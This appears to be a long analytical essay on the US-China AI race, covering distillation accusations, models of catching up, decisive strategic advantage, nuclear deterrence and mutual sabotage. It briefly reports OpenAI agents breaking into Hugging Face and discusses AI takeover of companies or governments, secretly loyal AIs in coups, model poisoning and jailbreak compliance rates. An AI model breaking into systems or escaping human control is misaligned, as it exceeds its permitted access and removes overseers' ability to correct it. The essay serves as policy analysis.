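On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the models each company had used. They accused DeepSeek of running campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and wrote that Zhipu had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

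The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They added that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the data it got this way. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse the government of directing them.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, but the Chinese government did. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere distill, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).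 Beijing had already countered in July by accusing American AI firms of training models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

Moonshot had answered a similar charge that month, after Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused it of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the charge implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Xian left out the few days in June when Fable 5 was available before its suspension, but even a month is very little time to collect the data and train on it. Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. This doesn't clear Moonshot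 of using older American models, which the agencies accused it of in September.

A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, also denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot says these made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked Moonshot for releasing K3's weights but conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance. His concession is the most telling support for Moonshot's denial, because OpenAI had itself accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, and Ball had good reason to blame distillation if he thought it was the explanation.

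Some analysts give most of the credit to efficiency. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group says Chinese developers couldn't afford the usual method of calculating "attention", which relates each piece of a text to the others, so they found ways to make it about ten times simpler. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, found that Chinese models handled around 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American price. Kanitkar's finding is weaker evidence of real invention than Burke's example, because it shows only that the models are cheap to use, and a distilled model could be cheap too.

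Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers considerably without being the main reason they are close behind American firms. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it "far from being the primary driver" of their progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups, because giants such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Anthropic disagrees, saying that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It can see the traffic to its own models, which the other commentators can't, but it also wants tighter restrictions on its competitors. The best test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, which only its developer could do.

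Stopping distillation would be hard. The American agencies suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers, but a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to prevent distillation completely while companies sell access to their best models.

### Papers, people and open weights

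A follower can also copy the leader's methods. Just knowing that something is possible helps researchers decide where to put their effort. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small group of academics knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months they had built a system that scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. DeepSeek likewise followed OpenAI's o1 with R1 in months. Epoch estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

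Even with a perfect description of a new method, a follower would still be behind, because it might need three months to train a model with it while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't rely on copying other developers' methods. Leaders can also learn from what followers publish, including DeepSeek's methods for making models cheaper to train and run. In Gan's model, full publication removes the motive to race, but real companies publish only some of what they know.

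Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but they mostly move to richer companies. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring is therefore more useful to a rich follower such as Meta, which spent heavily to recruit researchers from OpenAI, than to a Chinese start-up. There is no good estimate of how many months of progress a follower gains from each new employee.

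Open-weight models give followers a finished model to build on, and leading developers can use them too. Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from using GPT and Claude this way. As open models improve, developers can also train on their answers instead of those from closed models, so cutting off access to Claude would slow Chinese developers less. But in early 2026 the best open models were an average of eight points behind the closed frontier, so a developer that learned only from them would have to close that gap itself.

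Publishing weights also spreads AI capabilities far beyond the companies in the race. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier, although the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to the tests. Safeguards don't spread as reliably. In a government test cited by Anthropic, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy.

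### Stolen weights and falling costs

Stealing a model's weights would close a gap much faster than distillation. A thief who copied the file of weights would have the whole model, including any abilities the developer had not yet released. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and the copy would soon be out of date. Stolen algorithms could be more useful in the long run because they would improve every model the thief trained afterwards. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

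The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined government. If so, racing may help the follower. An American company could take enormous risks to build superhuman AI first, only for China to steal it shortly afterwards.

Followers also gain from falling prices. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $28 in six months and less than $8 in a year. The rate varies greatly with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year for two mathematics tests, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for different levels of performance.

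These are mostly the costs of using a model, and they fall for the leader too, so cheaper AI doesn't by itself narrow the lead. But it lets many more developers and users afford any given ability, including a dangerous one, within a year or two of its first appearance.

### A simple model of catching up

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its actual rate since September 2024. The follower gains 8 points a year by its own work and also copies a share *k* of the remaining gap *G* each year. The gap then changes at a yearly rate of

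14 − 8 − *kG* = 6 − *kG*.

The gap *G* stops changing when *kG* = 6, so it settles at 6/*k*, which is 8 points when *k* is 0.75. The 8 points a year and *k* are invented for illustration. Because *k* is chosen to give the same gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models in early 2026, the match isn't evidence for the model.

| Share of the gap copied each year (*k*) | Where the gap settles | Gap after two years, starting from 8 points |
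|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8 points (7 months) | 8 points |
| 0.375 | 16 points (14 months) | 12 points |
| 0.25 | 24 points (21 months) | 14 points |
| 0 | it grows by 6 points a year | 20 points |

If secrecy cut copying in half, the gap would eventually double, but it would take almost two years to get halfway there. Anthropic hopes that better policy could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. At the usual pace, a 12-month lead is 14 points. To reach that lead in two years in this model, the United States would have to prevent about two thirds of all copying, including copying from papers and open models as well as distillation. Tighter limits on chips could make this easier by reducing the 8 points a year that the follower gains by itself.

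The leader can also keep a model private. If followers can't learn from the leader's last 4 points of progress, the gap settles at 12 points instead of 8.

More copying narrows the gap but never closes it. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy, and its own work is slower than the leader's, so it stops gaining before it draws level. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, drew a stronger conclusion: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That would be true of a company that only copied. Lambert points out that a student model can surpass its teacher. His example is one of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet models, which became the company's best and, he thinks, owed much to distillation from the larger Opus models. Sonnet had other improvements too, and a Chinese developer would likewise need something of its own to get ahead, though it might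 also combine the strengths of several American models.

### What would let a follower pass

A new method could put a follower ahead at once. A method worth 10 points would turn an 8-point deficit into a 2-point lead. If the follower then went back to gaining 8 points a year, the leader would pass it again within four months, or sooner by copying the method. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute can push a developer to try riskier ideas, because it has less to lose if an experiment fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of it.

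To stay ahead, a follower has to improve faster than the leader through its own work. Under Gan's rule that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, a follower going from 8 to 14 points a year would need about three times its current compute, even if the leader added none. China has the electricity for this but not the chips. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek delayed its V4 model because it tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI doubts that the gap in capability will narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

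Anthropic warns that Chinese developers can also speed up their own research by using American models as assistants. This would give them some of the benefits of automated research, though a leader that kept its best research models private would still have better assistants.

Copying matters even for a follower that improves faster than the leader. Suppose a follower starts 8 points behind and could gain 15 points a year without copying. It would take eight years to catch up through its own work alone, but only about two and a half if it kept copying at the same rate.

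The follower could also pass if the leader slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind in capability but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so its progress would slow once these stopped improving. Similarly, in the simple model, the leader covers 8 points in seven months, but the follower would need a year to cover them on its own, or nine months if it could still learn from the leader's existing models.

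The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down could even leave the United States with a larger lead, if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft. This depends on how likely theft is. Suppose the leader starts 8 points ahead and halves its pace for a year, and that doing so makes its models impossible to steal. It ends the year about 3 points ahead. If it races instead, it stays 8 points ahead unless China steals its best model at the end of the year, which eliminates the lead. Slowing down then gives the larger expected lead only if the chance of theft is above roughly 60 percent. A milder slowdown, to 10 points a year, would leave a lead of about 5 points, so it would be better than racing if the chance of theft were above about 35 percent. Both thresholds would be lower if the better security kept protecting the leader's models in later years.

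## Could a lead become lasting power over everyone else?

Anthropic's eight-day lead in November 2026 gave it no power over anyone. Four things have to happen for a leader in AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and then dominate everyone else. The leader's AI has to be much more capable than anyone else's. The gap has to last long enough for the leader to use it. In that time, the leader has to turn the AI's ability into weapons, cyberattacks or wealth. The leader also has to be willing to use them to dominate others.

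The steps in this argument aren't independent, because very fast progress makes the first three more likely together, so the argument is stronger than its number of steps suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance of a very fast takeoff, and that each of those three steps has an 80 percent chance of happening in a fast takeoff and a 20 percent chance otherwise. Each then has a 38 percent chance overall. If they were independent, all three would happen between 5 and 6 percent of the time. Here they all happen 16 percent of the time, almost always in a fast takeoff. The example shows why people who disagree about takeoff also disagree about domination.

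### How long a lead would have to last

Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project with no close rival, because rivals in past technological races were usually months or years behind. If takeoff lasted years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a slower takeoff could also produce a single dominant power. He restates the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, suggesting that a 30-year lead in technology has plausibly been enough to dominate everyone else since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

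The same review explains why he gave the argument up. Faster progress shortens the lead a company needs in order to dominate, but it also shortens the lead the company has. Suppose the leader has made 90 discoveries that its rival hasn't, and the rival makes 30 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts making discoveries ten times as fast, that lead shrinks to less than four months. The leader could stay three years ahead if it made all its own discoveries and shared none, but not if it got 90 percent of its new ideas from public research. Kokotajlo still thought domination was possible if a single company was doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

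The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind the American ones. By Kokotajlo's rule, a lead of that length would be decisive only if technology advanced 40 to 90 times as fast as it did in the industrial era and the lead didn't shrink in the meantime. Theft could end the lead sooner. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined, well-funded state. It puts AI companies at level two or three and says they are unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months.

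### Defeating a country with nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case that a lead could become military dominance. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of his essays, he expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI follows about a year later. That AI would accelerate every field of science and technology, and the country that controlled it would have better weapons of every kind. He thinks that advantage could eventually overcome even a nuclear deterrent.

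James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it very hard to invade. To overcome this deterrent, a leader in AI would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

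A strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. If the enemy has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. To be 90 percent sure, it would need a success rate of 99.95 percent per launcher. Proponents can fairly reply that the attacker would combine the strike with missile defence. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and the defence stopped 95 percent of them, a 99 percent success rate per launcher would give the attacker a 90 percent chance of escaping unharmed. That still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. As Fearon points out, nobody could rehearse such an attack, so the attacker would never know its true odds.

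The defender can also make the problem harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its submarines to a large inland lake. It could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it was concerned about American missile defences.

Cheap manufacturing could weaken this defence. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) estimates that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth. The leader could then add sensors and interceptors faster than a country with weaker AI could add decoys and submarines. This argument is better than one based on a single wonder weapon, because it explains why Fearon's countermeasures might come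 too late. But the lead would have to last long enough for the leader to build the hardware.

Even a brilliant design takes time to build. Fearon notes that a new drone still needs factories, suppliers, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. A chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, so a leader with a nine-month advantage would have to fight mostly with what its existing factories could make. Cyberattacks avoid this delay, since an AI that finds a flaw in an enemy's software can use it the same day. Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications could greatly help conventional forces for a while. He expects the effect on nuclear weapons to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired its systems.

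Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He argues that nobody can plan a defence against an AI that is assumed to have unlimited powers. He adds that racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is true, but it doesn't weaken Fearon's point about racing, since an AI that could control foreign leaders could presumably control the leaders at home.

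Fearon's case is strong for the near future, but it applies directly only to the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. The others would have to rely on an ally's. Nuclear weapons don't guarantee influence either. North Korea is safe from invasion but still poor. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as nearly disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if China merely stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons are a good defence against an invasion that overthrows the government, but they can't stop another country's economy from growing.

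### Outgrowing everyone else

Europe once turned an industrial lead into rule over much of the world. In 1790, Europe and China each had between a quarter and a third of the world's manufacturing. By 1900, Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land, according to CNAS (2021). But this took over a century, and the power was divided among several rival empires.

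Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how AI might do the same for one country without a war. Today, larger economies don't grow faster just because of their size. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce still more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. A bloc with 60 percent of the world economy would at first grow 1.5 times as fast as a bloc with the other 40 percent. By the time the larger bloc had grown tenfold, it would have 86 percent of the total, and after growing a hundredfold, 98 percent.

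The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if every country had the same AI, the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

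Davidson is less sure that a leader could stop others from copying its technology. An American AI would be most valuable where it had factories and workers to direct, and most of those are abroad. A German manufacturer might use it to learn how to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by companies that compete fiercely with one another. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely version is an alliance that extends its current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

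A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes how easily technology would spread, arguing that once AIs did all the secret research, no human employee would know enough to sell or leak it. This seems right for the research itself, but a rival could still buy one of the resulting robots and take it apart.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND Corporation study, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and each of these can help the others grow. In about half of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two economies tended back towards equality. Lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap only from 42 to 60 percent, so how the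 economies developed afterwards mattered more than the length of the lead.

Sytsma chose the model's values at random from wide ranges, so these percentages aren't forecasts. In about five eighths of the range for technology, a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead. Of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent used values from that part of the range. When a lead in technology tended to shrink instead, only about 5 percent of simulations reached such a gap. The result therefore depends mainly on whether recursive self-improvement works well enough to widen a lead.

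Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong effort to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Even with such technology, the gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold. A follower with nuclear weapons would see the gap growing and might use force before then.

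### Four years with the only bomb

The United States had a lead that seemed decisive when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That lead lasted four years, longer than any lead over China in AI that Epoch AI has measured. Yet communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. President Harry Truman responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

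Part of the reason is that the lead was smaller than it looked. In the summer of 1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and roughly 30 aircraft that could carry them. A military committee concluded in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. By the time the United States had well over a hundred bombs, the Soviet Union was about to test its own, copied from the American design with the help of spies.

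American leaders also chose not to try. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed such control in 1946 without the threat, and the Soviets refused. The Americans also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. In 1948, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, so they had little reason to start a terrible war right away.

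This history is good evidence that a monopoly on a new technology doesn't automatically bring domination, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. An atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, run the factory that makes it or plan the campaign, and the American monopoly ended before the arsenal was large enough. A superintelligence might do all of this itself. Bostrom also thought human governments hold back because they dislike risk, disagree among themselves and gain less from each addition to their power. He warned that an AI acting for itself might have none of these reasons to hold back.

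### Why a company is weaker than a state

To operate, a company needs electricity, chips and the permission of a government that has police, courts and an army. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could use its authority over Anthropic, the company with the best models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter on June 12 that, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

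Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The department then let selected partners back in and lifted the controls on June 30. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon after the order that the government had not published it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

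A company that can lose its best product because of a government letter could not openly dominate the world. But the letter restricted foreigners' access, so it wouldn't by itself have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the models for research. A government can easily stop a company from selling a model it knows about, but it would find it much harder to notice that a company had privately built a far more capable one.

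Forethought considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". Davidson's analysis leaves out military intervention, the threat a company has most reason to fear. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a company that takes over its government from within instead of fighting it, using AI for lobbying and activism and perhaps breaking some rules. He usually pictures AIs doing this after they have taken over the company.

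### Seizing the leading state from within

The same danger could come from a president or a general. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that Fearon cites, Davidson and two co-authors name heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as people who might seize power. These people would do so by replacing human staff with AIs "singularly loyal" to one person, perhaps secretly, and those AIs may control armies of robots and drones.

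This would remove an old protection against tyranny. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but commanders of elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of drones that obeyed one man would have attacked. Replacing officials with equally obedient AIs would likewise remove people who might refuse to falsify an election or arrest a judge.

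A coup could also make the United States more determined to dominate other countries. Davidson doubts that the country, as a democracy, would cut off friendly democracies and make itself poorer to outgrow them. A small group that had seized power at home might do so, and with obedient AIs running the government and much of the economy, it could block the sales that spread technology abroad. Americans who want their country to win the race as protection against a foreign dictatorship therefore also have to worry that winning could lead to a dictatorship at home.

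The June order shows how hard it is to guard against both companies and governments. A single department that can act in a day without consulting anyone can stop a reckless company quickly, but a president could use the same power to keep the best models for a few loyal officials. Courts, Congress and outside auditors would be better protection if they had access to comparable AI and could check a model for hidden loyalties before the army or the civil service relied on it.

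### Control of the winning AI

None of this helps a leader that can't control its AI. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a country gains an advantage from AI only if it remains in control of that AI. A very fast takeoff would make a large lead more likely, but it would also leave less time to check whether each new model was safe before it helped to build the next. Sytsma assumes that the leader can control its AI, including in simulations where the leader becomes 100 times as rich.

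Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with superintelligence might replace the present rivalry between countries with a hierarchy, but add that an AI beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were already hard to control, though far from superintelligent.

This risk is greatest in the fast takeoffs that the case for domination relies on. Suppose a leader has a 16 percent chance of being able to dominate everyone, nearly all of it from a very fast takeoff, but loses control of its AI in half of those takeoffs. Its own chance falls to about 8 percent, and there is an almost equal chance that the AI has the power instead. In that case, the country that built the AI would be as helpless as its rivals.

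## Would rivals attack or sabotage the leader?

A rival that expected the leader to dominate it might try to stop the leader's AI project before it succeeded. China or Russia could use hackers, saboteurs or missiles. An open attack on American data centres looks unlikely today, because Chinese developers are only months behind and an attack could start a nuclear war. Covert sabotage seems more plausible, and both would become more likely if the lead began to widen.

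### Why a weaker state might strike first

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later. This can happen even if neither side wants to fight, because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. The leader could promise never to use superintelligence against its rivals, but once it had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that American promises would not reassure Russia, for example. Even a sincere president could lose the next election to someone who did not feel bound by the promise.

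Suppose China values its independence at 100, American domination at 0 and a nuclear war at −100. Suppose it also thinks the United States has a 60 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and, if that happens, a 75 percent chance of using the advantage to dominate China. The chance of domination is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent, so the expected value of waiting is 55.

China could instead attack American data centres, with a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If there is no war, the attack ends the danger 60 percent of the time, and otherwise leaves China's prospects unchanged. Striking is therefore worth

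0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 55) ≈ 64.

That is more than 55, so China strikes. If China believed an American promise that cut the 75 percent to 25 percent, waiting would be worth 85 and striking only 75, so it would wait. Without a promise it can believe, China strikes whenever it thinks the chance of domination is above about 31 percent.

The think tank IAPS suggests that the United States could make such a promise more believable by writing two rules into its AI. The AI must not help overthrow foreign governments, and it must block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. IAPS doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits, and China would also need to check that the most powerful AI followed the rules. IAPS also notes that dominating China might bring heavy losses even for a country that could do it, especially if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. That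 might restrain the United States, but China's independence would then depend on the United States deciding that the losses would be too great.

A follower that expects to catch up has less reason to attack the leader. China can hope to catch up by copying or stealing what it needs. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so it may have more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing American models.

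### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed turning this temptation into a system of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang began leading Meta's superintelligence work a few months later, and Meta's gigawatt campuses would be obvious targets under the proposed system.

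The system is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain AI dominance alone would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert operations that spoil training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff may arise by default. It also lists "model poisoning", or secretly corrupting a rival's model, and attacks on the supply of chips as possible methods.

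The clearest trigger for an attack or sabotage would be full recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". A rival would have reason to intervene because the leader could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the resulting AI, and the AI could threaten everyone if it didn't. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the leader's allies would have reason to worry.

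The threat is meant to deter a bid for dominance, since a government has little reason to pay for a crash programme that its rivals will wreck. To make the standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines, agree on an order of responses from mild to severe, and allow inspections of data centres. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a precedent by limiting defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

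### Red lines and hidden progress

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who is attacking, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: the ability to retaliate after a first strike, how likely retaliation is to succeed, and how hard it is to lose control of the weapons.

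Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to disable a threat before it is complete. Sabotage can do that even if nobody knows who was responsible. This is a good answer to the objections about retaliation and identifying the attacker. But a government would still have to know what its rival was doing, decide when to act, and have a way to stop it.

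AI improves in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which the leader advances gradually and no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a specific enough red line, and that vague red lines can also deter. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold.

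Anthropic's figures suggest that even the start of a recursion would be hard to identify. The share of its research that AI did with little supervision rose steeply between March and August 2026, but no single month would have been an obvious trigger for a missile strike. A rise that steep could still prompt a warning or a cyberattack, so unclear red lines weaken severe threats more than mild ones.

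The rival might not know how far the leader has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause early or mistaken attacks, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They also think most AI companies have such lax security that a capable state can find out what those companies are doing.

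Relying on lax security is also a problem because a spy who can read a company's research can probably steal its models too, and a rival with a stolen copy has less need to destroy the original. If the company then improves its security, the rival loses both its access to the models and its warning of the company's progress. IAPS therefore lists stopping short of the highest level of security among the policies that would support MAIM, but few American officials would want to tell a company to leave its best model within reach of Chinese spies.

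The threat could also fail because of timing. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Even with that much time, a rival couldn't safely wait until the end. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that whoever reached superintelligence first could prevent the other side's attack. The rival would have to act early, when it had the least evidence that an attack was necessary.

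### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney note that a government can rebuild data centres, bury them, or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to go underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

Today's largest sites are exposed to attack, but destroying a few of them might not be enough to stop the leader. Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one large training run might take only a few hits. Automated research would be harder to stop, because copies of the AI researchers could keep working wherever there were enough chips.

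An attack can also make the target more determined. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. A country that lost a data centre might likewise hide the next one and stop talking to its rivals about AI.

Escalation is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be more dangerous still. This table uses the payoffs from the earlier example to show how likely China must think American domination is before attacking is better than waiting. The probabilities are invented.

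| Attack | Ends the danger if there is no war | Starts a nuclear war | China attacks if it puts domination above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | 2% | 19% |
| Missiles against a few large sites | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Missiles against dispersed sites | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| Missiles against a few large sites, after an American pledge to retaliate | 60% | 30% | 83% |
| Missiles against dispersed sites, after such a pledge | 30% | 30% | Never |

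A cyberattack that usually fails is easier to justify here than a missile strike that usually works, because it is much less likely to start a war. The table also shows the appeal of an alternative that Wildeford and Delaney describe, in which the United States protects its data centres and commits to massive retaliation. They call it risky, partly because dispersing data centres takes years and China might attack before the work is finished.

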